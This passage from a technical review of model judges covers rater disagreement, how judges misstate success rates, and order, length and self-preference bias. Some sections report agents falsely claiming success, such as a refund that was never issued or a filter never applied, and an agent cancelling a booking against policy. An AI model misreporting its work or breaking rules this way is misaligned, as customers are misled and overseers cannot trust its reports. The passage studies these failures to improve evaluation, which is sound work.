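Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge chosen using the usual forced-choice method sometimes performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen using theirs. The tasks mostly involved short texts, but whole conversations are probably at least as open to different readings.

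If raters accept both verdicts too readily, every judge will look accurate, so a developer should report how many conversations the raters marked as unclear. The developer also has to decide how those conversations count towards the pass rate. A bank might fail a conversation if any reasonable reader could say it broke a rule against investment advice, but pass it on politeness if any reasonable reader could call it polite.

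People also change their standards while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for writing criteria and checking automated graders against their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but grading led them to revise those criteria and add new ones, which the researchers call criteria drift. The study was small and used single outputs, but its finding fits Husain's advice to read many conversations before writing a judge prompt.

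Agreement figures are hard to interpret when the grader's criteria drift. Suppose an expert at the bank grades 100 conversations and decides after the first 40 that the chatbot may repeat information if the customer seems confused. If she would now reverse six of her early verdicts, a judge that applies her final rule perfectly will match only 94 of her 100 recorded verdicts. A judge that copies her old rule could match more of the early ones. She can fix this by regrading the first 40, but new kinds of conversation may lead her to change the rule again after the judge is in use.

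Practice rounds can settle some of these questions before the main grading begins. Somasekharan and colleagues had their expert grade five practice cases, then reworded the instructions, including the definition of a partly preserved intent, where the expert's grades differed from the ones they expected. Intent still had the lowest agreement of their measures, so five cases were probably too few to make that definition clear.

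In the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to model judges. The assumptions they question include a more basic one, that a judge can stand in for human judgment. Researchers who collect human ratings of text often define the rated qualities loosely or inconsistently. If it is unclear what the human ratings measure, agreement with them doesn't show that a judge measures the right thing.

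In the bank's credit-limit conversation, for example, a human rater who doesn't do the subtraction may accept the chatbot's impossible explanation for the declined purchase. If the judge accepts it too, the two will agree even though the customer got a wrong explanation.

This objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. A careful person can nearly always tell whether a recipe contains nuts, so agreement with that person is good evidence that the judge is right. But raters may disagree with the customer about whether a conversation was helpful, so high agreement with the raters shows only that the judge shares their opinion. Chehbouni and colleagues discuss summarisation, data labelling and safety rather than customer conversations. Their argument is mainly about what the evidence can support, and it doesn't show that judges are usually wrong.

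### Narrower criteria, panels and a human yardstick

The most direct way for developers to respond to these problems is to write narrower criteria, which leave less room for different readings and for drift. Results from *MultiChallenge* and from Gosai and colleagues suggest that this works. But, as with the brand-voice checks, a reply can meet every narrow criterion and still be bad. To find out how often this happens, developers can have people also give an overall verdict on a sample of conversations, then count those that pass every criterion but fail overall.

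Another response is to use several raters, because one person's ratings can be very noisy. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and three trained annotators rated 70 emotionally sensitive dialogues from 1 to 10 on four qualities. The reliability of the annotators' average (intraclass correlation) was between 0.68 and 0.72, which implies only 0.41 to 0.46 for a single annotator. With only one annotator, it would have been hard to tell the judge's errors from the annotator's.

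A panel doesn't remove reasonable disagreements. If five experts split three to two over whether a chatbot should have asked a follow-up question, the majority label looks the same as a unanimous one. Keeping the individual votes lets a developer see whether the judge's errors fall on conversations the experts also found difficult.

The votes also allow a comparison between the judge and an additional human annotator. Deng and colleagues' reliability figures give an estimate of how well a fourth annotator's ratings would have correlated with the average of the other three. The estimate is the square root of the product of the single-annotator reliability and the reliability of the average. For ethical guidance, this is √(0.424 × 0.688) = 0.54.

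| Quality | GPT-4o's correlation with the annotators' average | Expected for a fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o did about as well as another person on tone and empathy, and probably worse on the other two. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o's figures are rank correlations and the margin of error with 70 dialogues is about 0.2. The researchers link the weak result on ethical guidance to lower agreement among people, but their annotators agreed slightly more about ethical guidance than about tone. How easily a criterion can be checked doesn't fully explain the results, since empathy is no easier to define than ethical guidance. Perhaps GPT-4o could rate empathy by recognising caring language in the text, whereas rating ethical guidance required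 judging what the user should have been told.

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, used a Mistral model to rate dialogues in which a chatbot corrects health misinformation. Its ratings of overall quality matched the human average exactly in 73% of cases, and the researchers conclude that it is a reliable substitute for human raters. But measured by Scott's pi, the model agreed with the annotators less well than they agreed with one another. Its score for overall quality was 0.55, while theirs ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across the separate qualities they rated.

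Low agreement between a judge and an expert is hard to diagnose without knowing how often experts agree with each other. Somasekharan and colleagues mention that raters disagreed most about intent and explicit warnings during calibration, but they give no figures, and a single expert labelled all 80 cases. The kappas of 0.05 to 0.09 on intent could mean that the judges were poor or that a second expert would have disagreed with the first just as often. If experts hardly agree with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement and still be unreliable, so the developer should rewrite the criterion before looking for a better judge.

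## Tests of goal judgements against expert labels and recorded outcomes

Human raters who read the same transcript as the judge can make the same mistakes. A stricter test compares the judge's verdicts with a record of what the agent changed, or with the verdicts of someone who has more information, such as an expert who can open the website the agent used. Most of these tests use agents that operate websites, phones or computers without talking to a user, but two recent ones use simulated customer service conversations.

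### How far a judge misstates the success rate

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents doing tasks such as shopping and posting on forums. Experts reviewed the screenshots and actions and decided whether each agent had achieved its goal. When a second expert labelled one agent's trajectories, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and the original tests' programmed rules.

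A judge based on GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About 30% of the trajectories it passed were failures, and it marked about 17% of successful trajectories as failures. The rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they marked about 44% of successful trajectories as failures.

Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported to true successes, because recall is correct passes divided by true successes and precision is correct passes divided by reported successes. For the GPT-4o judge this ratio is 83.1 / 69.8 = 1.19, so the judge overstates success by 19%. For the rules it is 55.9 / 83.8 = 0.67, so they understate success by a third. If agents truly succeeded on 30% of tasks, the reported rate would be about 36% with the judge and 20% with the rules.

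The ratio is 1 whenever precision equals recall, even if both are low. A judge with 70% precision and 70% recall reports the right success rate even though 30% of its passes are wrong, because it makes as many false passes as false fails. An accurate pass rate therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are accurate.

A developer also can't correct the GPT-4o judge by dividing every result by 1.19, because the error differs between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks:

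| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programmed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated Claude's success by 16% and Qwen's by 58%. Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under both the judge and the rules, but nine points lower under the experts' labels.

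Several of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the attempt. In another task, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped before checkout, and the judge described this as a purchase.

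All of these judge models are old, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current models. The relationship between precision, recall and reported success holds for any judge.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), five newer models each used six methods to judge 931 trajectories from agents operating Android apps. Between two and four people labelled each trajectory and settled disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, while a judge that passed every trajectory would have been right 53% of the time. As in the role-keeping study, the highest accuracy doesn't show that the judge was better than a person.

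The most accurate judge used the simplest method, which gave it the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread over the whole trajectory. Other methods split the task into subgoals or asked several structured questions. The simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons with these methods and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it also used fewer tokens, about 3,500 per trajectory compared with 19,000 to 22,000 for the two most elaborate methods.

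Giving the judge the last 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. But when the researchers used 192 screenshots and shrank them to keep the total number of pixels the same, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Some goal metrics receive only the assistant's final reply, which is the conversational equivalent of the last screenshot. The phone results suggest that this lowers accuracy, although screenshots and messages differ too much for these results to predict by how much.

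The judge models also made opposite kinds of mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the trajectories that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 trajectories were false fails, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. Qwen often accepted partial results or overlooked a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot.

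Two judges can be equally accurate even if one is stricter than the other. On the tasks from the AndroidWorld phone benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 75.6%, so it would understate the success rate by 19%. Qwen had a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 93.6%, so it would overstate the rate by 17%. If a team switched from GPT-5.2 to Qwen, its measured success rate could rise by more than 40% without any change to its agent.

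When the researchers ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, the choice of judge moved some by up to 13 places. Judges with a higher F1 produced rankings closer to the human one (a correlation of 0.90), but precision had no relationship with ranking quality. A very strict judge can have high precision but miss so many successes that its ranking is poor.

Developers can adjust how strict a judge is by combining several methods and changing how many must vote for success. With GPT-5-mini, passing a trajectory when at least three of six methods voted for success gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%, which would understate the number of successes by 29%. The stricter rule suits choosing training examples, where a false pass does the most harm, but not estimating how many users got what they wanted.

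### Customer service conversations

*τ²-Bench* (2025) provides the closest match to grading a support chat. Like its predecessor, τ-bench, it uses simulated customers. Depending on the task, a program compares the final database with the expected one, checks that the agent gave the required information, or checks for particular actions.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 of these conversations, in which customers wanted help with flights or retail orders. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript and tool log without seeing the expected outcome. Its verdicts compare with the program's as follows:

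| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program passes** | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| **Program fails** | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| **Total** | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge and the program agreed on 56.2% of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07. Passing every conversation would have given 53.4% agreement. The judge passed 96% of conversations, while the program passed 53%. When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so running it more often would not have helped.

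The program's verdicts could have been the wrong ones, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels for whether the agent handled the task correctly matched the program's verdicts 81.8% of the time and the judge's 58.4% of the time. The judge passed about 92% of the conversations that the two people failed. Their labels are a modest standard because both annotators came from one organisation and one was the study's author, but this can't explain such a large gap.

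Giving the judge more information helped little. Adding the company's full policy to the prompt raised the judge's agreement with the human labels to 62.2%. The original set-up shortened long transcripts, but showing the judge the full text changed agreement by at most two points.

In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation. As with the bank customer who asks for a forbidden credit limit, the right verdict depends on whether the judge is asked if the customer got what they wanted or if the agent did what it should have done.

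Human labellers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a change it should not have, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all of them. The strongest judge model in the study passed 6. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program that only checked for changes where there should have been none also caught all 11. This is weak evidence that the program is a good judge, because an unexpected change was part of the definition of these cases.

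*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies conversations in which the agent's last message claims success but the program records a failure. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Of 1,730 failed conversations from eight model families, 36% ended with such a claim. The share was 45–48% for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result.

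Five judge models then tried to distinguish these false successes from true ones, using several prompts. Advani measured them with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with that message included, which suggests that the confident ending misled it. Showing the judge the full task specification gave 0.63.

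This test is harder than ordinary grading because it left out the failures that agents openly admitted. Those made up 44% of all failures, and a judge can catch them just by reading the last message. An AUROC of 0.64 therefore understates how well a judge would do on all conversations. But the test covers the failures that matter most to a bank, because neither the customer nor the staff will know that anything went wrong.

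The judges missed some of the evidence available in the conversations. A small classifier that counts words and short phrases, trained on labelled conversations, scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. If staff had time to review a tenth of all conversations, the classifier would have found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the conversations it flagged would have been false alarms. It also depended on the vocabulary of one business. Its score dropped to between 0.67 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would need its own labelled failures to use this method.

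### Errors in programmed checks

The table below gives the ratio of recall to precision for judges and programs from three of these studies, measured against human labels. The customer service figures are calculated from the error rates that Im reports.

| Tasks | Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported / true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-4o judge | 70% | 83% | 1.19 |
| Web | Program | 84% | 56% | 0.67 |
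| Phone (AndroidWorld) | Qwen judge | 80% | 94% | 1.17 |
| Phone (AndroidWorld) | GPT-5.2 judge | 94% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Phone (AndroidWorld) | Program | 99% | 87% | 0.88 |
| Customer service | GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58% | 97% | 1.67 |
| Customer service | Program | 87% | 80% | 0.93 |

All three programs understate success, mainly because they accept only the outcomes their designers anticipated. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, but the rule marks this wrong because it accepts only the park's name. A model judge would probably accept the full sentence.

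The customer service program comes closest to the true success rate, but 18% of its verdicts differ from the human labels. It wrongly failed 11.2% of all conversations and wrongly passed 7.0%, and these errors mostly cancel out when the success rate is calculated.

Programs can also pass a conversation in which the agent broke the rules but reached the right result. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited by Advani, used a method that relies partly on model judges and found procedural violations in 27–78% of the conversations that τ-bench counts as successes. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), cited by Im, found that in airline tasks from the newer benchmark, 8–17% of the agents' changes violated policy even when the final database was correct.

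Other test designers have responded by checking the programs' verdicts themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes office tasks from a benchmark whose scripts compare an agent's files with correct ones. The researchers inspected every trajectory by hand because the scripts can't cover all the details and exceptions.

### Whether a reference helps the judge

In principle, a judge should do better when it can compare the result with a correct one. Verma and colleagues, whose data on three-level scales appeared earlier, tested this by having six judges grade the same tool-calling plans with and without the correct plan as a reference. The agents wrote the plans but did not carry them out, and there was no conversation.

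The main measure was "alignment", or how close a judge's scores were to a program's. If the program scores the order of a plan's steps at 0.33 and the judge scores it at 1, the gap is 0.67 and alignment on that measure is 33%. Alignment of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the judge's verdicts were right.

The researchers made the queries harder by wording them more vaguely, while keeping the correct plan the same. Alignment fell both with and without the reference, but about 1.5 times faster without it. On the hardest queries without a reference, all six judges, whatever their size, averaged 77–82% across the models that wrote the plans. Individual results ranged from 69% to 85%. Verma and colleagues call the 77–82% range a structural ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task.

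The ceiling looks less mysterious beside a judge that gives every plan full marks. Its alignment would equal the average score that the program gave the plans, which the paper also reports. These are the figures for hard queries without a reference:

| Model that wrote the plans | Alignment of the six judges | Alignment if every plan got full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83–85% | 84.5% |
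| Qwen3-32B | 81–82% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78–81% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76–79% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 69–73% | 65.5% |

On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the judges did no better than a rule that never finds a fault, and on the other plans they beat that rule by 1 to 8 points. The prompt encouraged leniency by telling judges to start from full marks when they had no reference. Starting from half marks raised alignment by up to 1 point for the three models at the top of the table and by 4 to 6 points for the two at the bottom. Much of the convergence probably reflects the six judges being lenient in the same way.

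The reference helped some judges but made GPT-5.4 worse by 1.5 points overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse by 3.9. Verma and colleagues suggest "over-anchoring", meaning the judge relies on the reference instead of examining the plan. In one example, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The plan leaves out the shelf life. With the reference, which includes that step, Gemini gave the plan full marks for its sequence. Without it, Gemini gave half marks, which is closer to the program's 0.67, but it criticised a repeated step rather than the missing one.

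Verma and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the judges a reference from a different task. Gemini's alignment was the same as with the correct reference on medium and hard queries, and slightly higher on easy ones. They say this confirms that Gemini anchors to any reference. But if Gemini had compared each plan with the wrong reference, it should have marked nearly every plan down, and its alignment should have fallen sharply. The result fits better with the idea that including a reference in the prompt changes how Gemini grades, whatever the reference contains.

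The over-anchoring explanation has other gaps. The paper's main text describes judges as penalising harmless differences from the reference, but the examples show Gemini 2.5 Pro being too generous. The researchers did not run the wrong-reference test on GPT-5.4, which did about a point better on hard queries with the reference. Over-anchoring is a reasonable hypothesis about Gemini but little more than a guess about GPT-5.4. Developers who add references should check that they improve the judge's verdicts.

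### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge given a reference for what should have happened may still not know what actually happened. Shi and colleagues let judges check this in a test of 516 trajectories from 155 tasks that involve web research, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they recreated the state in which the agent had left the computer, so that a judge with tools could open documents or query the database before giving its verdict.

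Access to tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 0.59 to 0.72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, so a stronger model can partly make up for lacking tools. This result doesn't quite support the paper's claim that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them.

The gains from tools ranged from 31 and 25 points on presentations to only 2 and 6 on database tasks, which most resemble checking a booking. The database scores were also low. Both judges had an F1 of 0.66 without tools, and they scored 0.67 and 0.73 with them. Passing every trajectory would score about 0.67, because the researchers arranged for roughly half to be successes. A judge that can query a database still has to work out which records to look for and what they should contain.

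For a deployed chatbot, this approach would mean giving the judge read-only access to systems such as the booking database, although an ordinary program could do the simplest checks more cheaply.

### Judging intermediate steps

A judge can decide which parts of a task the agent completed instead of giving one verdict on the whole task. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 305 long computer tasks with 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. People labelled every step of the agents' trajectories, producing 67,264 labels. For each step, the judge had to identify the subgoal and decide whether it was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it.

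| What the judge decided about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol (macro F1) | People (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step was for | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over whole trajectories, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, against 95.6% for people. This is much better than the customer service results, only partly because the model is newer. Each subgoal was a specific written statement, similar to the grading notes that Chong and colleagues use, and the judge had a screenshot of every step. In Im's conversations, the judge had to work out what the agent should have done.

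*EVIDENT* (2026) reports a similar contrast in 126 trajectories from agents that operate graphical interfaces. People and model judges rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen evidence for what it told the user.

The judge was worst at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, for example because a menu lacked the necessary option, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5.1%. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible with reasoning switched off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that feasibility can be ambiguous, because an option that seems to be missing may be in a menu the agent hasn't opened. But people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them. If this also happens in conversations, a judge might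 fail a chatbot for not doing something the bank's systems could not do.

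## Experiments that reveal judge biases

Controlled experiments can reveal why a judge makes mistakes, whereas comparing it with experts or a database mainly shows how often it does. In some experiments, researchers change one detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as which of two conversations comes first, and check whether the verdict changes. In others, they add one flaw that the judge should catch and check whether it does.

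The first kind of experiment needs no human labels. Researchers show a judge two conversations, then swap their order and ask again. If the judge picks whichever conversation comes first both times, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. In the second kind, researchers plant a flaw in a conversation, so they already know the correct answer.

Work on these biases goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues described three of them, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it themselves. Most later tests also use single answers, so their results may not carry over to a yes-or-no verdict on one conversation.

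### Planting one flaw in one turn

*RankJudge*, which Tang and colleagues released in May 2026, is the fullest test of this kind on conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs of conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and companies' annual reports. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same document, but one has a single flaw in a single turn. The flaw is one of seven types: the assistant contradicts itself, evades the question, buries the answer, invents an answer, forgets an instruction, fails to ask what an ambiguous question means, or refuses a question that the document answers.

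GPT-5.5 wrote the flawed and sound conversations separately, because if one were a copy of the other with a single reply changed, a judge could find the flaw just by looking for the difference. Both conversations put the assistant under the same pressure. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the sound conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

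In one pair, the user asks whether certain variables in a machine learning method are learned. One assistant correctly answers that they are not, according to the paper, while the other claims it can't tell from the material. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, chose the better conversation and found the flawed turn, but labeled the flaw as evasion instead of unnecessary refusal. It got no credit, because a judge has to get all three right. In another pair, about Monsanto's 2010 annual report, 17 of the 21 judges chose the better conversation, but only 13 got all three right.

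GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs and rejected 379 because the plan was inconsistent, the conversations didn't follow the plan, or a claim outside the flawed turn had no support in the document. Tang and colleagues then dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, since such pairs can't help rank the judges.

They ranked the judges with Elo ratings, as in chess, treating each pair as an opponent that a judge either beats or loses to. A judge with rating J has a 1 / (1 + 10^((P − J)/400)) chance of getting a pair with rating P right. The judges' ratings ran from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hardest flaw was failing to ask for clarification, with a median rating of 1525. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, both at 849. Putting these ratings into the formula gives the following chances of success on a typical pair:

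| Judge | No request for clarification | Invented answer or unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959) | 92% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1510) | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b (762) | 1% | 38% |

A judge can check an invented answer or a refusal against the document, but to detect a missing clarifying question, it has to recognise that the user's message had more than one meaning. Weak judges also tended to label every flaw as evasion, overusing that label by up to 42 percentage points. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 four times, but it still did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with the original prompt.

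Some of the apparent difficulty may come from bad labels. The researchers inspected 120 of the remaining 703 pairs by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or wrong. Eleven of the 17 were about missing requests for clarification, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a question was ambiguous. They then removed the hardest 5% of pairs, where the bad labels were concentrated, which left 652.

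The human check is weaker than it sounds because the researchers inspected the pairs themselves and could see the intended answer and the judges' reasoning. The paper's main text describes the 120 inspected pairs as a random sample, but according to an appendix, they were pairs already suspected of being noisy. If the sample was random, roughly 80 of the 583 uninspected pairs would also be doubtful, and removing the hardest 34 can't have eliminated them all. If the inspected pairs were already suspect, probably fewer of the uninspected ones are doubtful.

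A developer who grades one conversation at a time has nothing to compare it with. Tang and colleagues tested this setting by having judges separately score each conversation in 100 pairs from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, but the gap was below 1 point for the three weakest judges. The judges' ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking when they compared the conversations in the same pairs, so skill at one task only roughly predicts skill at the other. The prompt also asked whether the conversation was flawed, yes or no, but the published analysis uses the scores, so it doesn't show how often judges would fail a sound conversation.

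### Order of presentation and position of the flaw

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures order bias on pairs of single answers. Reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12–15% of those from the MiniMax models. A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts must be wrong at least 7.35% of the time across the two orders, because one of the two verdicts is wrong each time they differ.

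More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges. Part of this correlation is inevitable, since a judge that keeps changing its verdicts can't be very accurate. The problem was also much worse with long conversations for two of the four models that Züfle and colleagues tested.

This bias can't occur when the judge sees only one conversation, as *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) notes of its own judge, which scores sales dialogues one at a time. But such a judge might have a comparable bias, detecting a flaw near the end of a transcript but missing the same flaw near the beginning.

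A search found no experiment that moved the same flaw to different places in a conversation. The *RankJudge* data could help because they record which turn is flawed, but Tang and colleagues break down their results by type of flaw, user behaviour and subject rather than by turn. Their conversations may also be too short to show much of an effect, since the one they print in full has only three turns.

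*Catching One in Five* reports a drop in recall for defects that span several turns, but this concerns how much of the conversation a judge needs rather than where the flaw is. An obvious mistake in the second turn, such as a reply in Vietnamese during an English session, might be easy to find even in a long transcript.

The other study, by Wang and colleagues, looked at phone agents and found that some judges relied too much on the last screenshot. In one task, the agent created a folder as requested and then went to another screen. The judges saw no folder at the end and marked the task as failed. Relying too much on the last screenshot explained 12 of the 48 errors that most methods shared when GPT-5-mini was the judge, but only 1 of 78 when Qwen was. Two of the five methods showed the judge only the last screenshot, so the set-up caused part of the problem. A judge of conversations could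 similarly miss a request that the assistant fulfilled early on, but a study of phone agents can't show how often that happens.

### Length

A judge could show length bias even when grading a single reply, by passing it more readily because it is long. The experiments, however, mostly compare answers. *When the Judge Changes* padded answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. As with order, the stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias. A search found no similar test of single yes-or-no verdicts.

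A test for length bias would need to separate bias from good reasons for preferring length. A longer reply may pass more criteria because it contains more of the required facts. When Züfle and colleagues paired high-rated conversations with low-rated ones, the better one was usually also longer, so a judge that favoured length would often have been correct. A developer could avoid this problem by adding a few sentences that add nothing useful to conversations that failed, then counting how many now pass.

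A judge of whole conversations could also prefer shorter ones, since a short support chat may look efficient. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tells its judge not to favour shorter dialogues. *Sell More, Play Less* gives credit only for progress that shows in the customer's replies, so a salesperson doesn't score higher just by talking more. Both precautions are sensible, but neither paper measures how large the bias would be without them.

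### Self-preference

A judge can overrate its own model's output even when it has no other output to compare it with. This matters because a company may use the same model as its chatbot and its judge.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as judges of yes-or-no criteria. The models answered the same prompts and then judged their own and one another's answers. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers has a ratio of 1.5.

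One set of criteria was simple enough for a program to check, such as a ban on commas. The ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The largest effect was on programming problems, where judges had to decide whether code would pass a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as that of unrelated models. This could be because GPT-5 is a better programmer and its mistakes are harder to spot, so the researchers sorted the cases into four groups by difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

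A model may give a developer a false pass on code it wrote itself, either because it favours its own work or because it misreads the problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it.

The health conversations from *HealthBench* are closer to ordinary chat, although the judge grades only the last reply. GPT-5 gave its own replies a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 4B gave its own 10.9. But five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were harsher on their own replies than on others. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71. Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for these criteria, so they used the majority verdict of five models. The result therefore shows how a judge departs from other models, not from doctors.

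Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. In the comma-style tests, yes-or-no criteria produced much less self-preference than direct comparisons between two answers, and about as much as numerical scores. Combining judges from several model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

Ye and colleagues found almost no bias by judges toward their own model family in long Chinese dialogues. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency and each model's ability, judges gave their own family an extra 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This is an average over three judge families, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out. Qwen 3.6 scored one Qwen version higher than expected and another lower.

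An appendix to Wang and colleagues' phone study shows why a simple comparison can mislead. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini wrongly passed 37.5% of its own family's failures and 10.7% of other agents' failures. That looks like strong self-preference. But the other judges also passed more of the GPT-5-mini agent's failures, which suggests that those failures were harder to spot. The researchers therefore subtracted the average gap for the other judges:

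| Judge and method | Gap between own and other failures passed | Same gap for the other judges | Self-preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, simplest method | +26.8 | +15.8 | +11.0 (0.8 to 21.0) |
| GPT-5-mini, all six methods | +14.6 | +12.5 | +2.1 (−3.4 to 7.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, simplest method | −14.8 | −11.6 | −3.2 (−8.3 to 2.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all six methods | −18.3 | −9.5 | −8.8 (−11.6 to −5.8) |

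All figures are in percentage points. The only sign of self-preference is the 11-point figure in the first row, which represents about six of 56 failed trajectories. Qwen was significantly harsher on its own family when the researchers combined all the methods.

Tang and colleagues also report self-preference, but their results may have another explanation. GPT-5.5 ranked second among judges when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. Opus ranked third when it had written them and eleventh when GPT-5.5 had. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed. However, the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so the judge was not choosing its own work over another model's. Each model may instead have been better at recognising the flaws it had planted, because it had planted them according to its own understanding of the categories. Anyone who uses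 synthetic conversations to choose a judge should still exclude the model that wrote them from the candidates.

Together, these tests suggest that self-preference can affect single yes-or-no verdicts but varies greatly between models and tasks. A developer can't assume it is negligible or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Leniency

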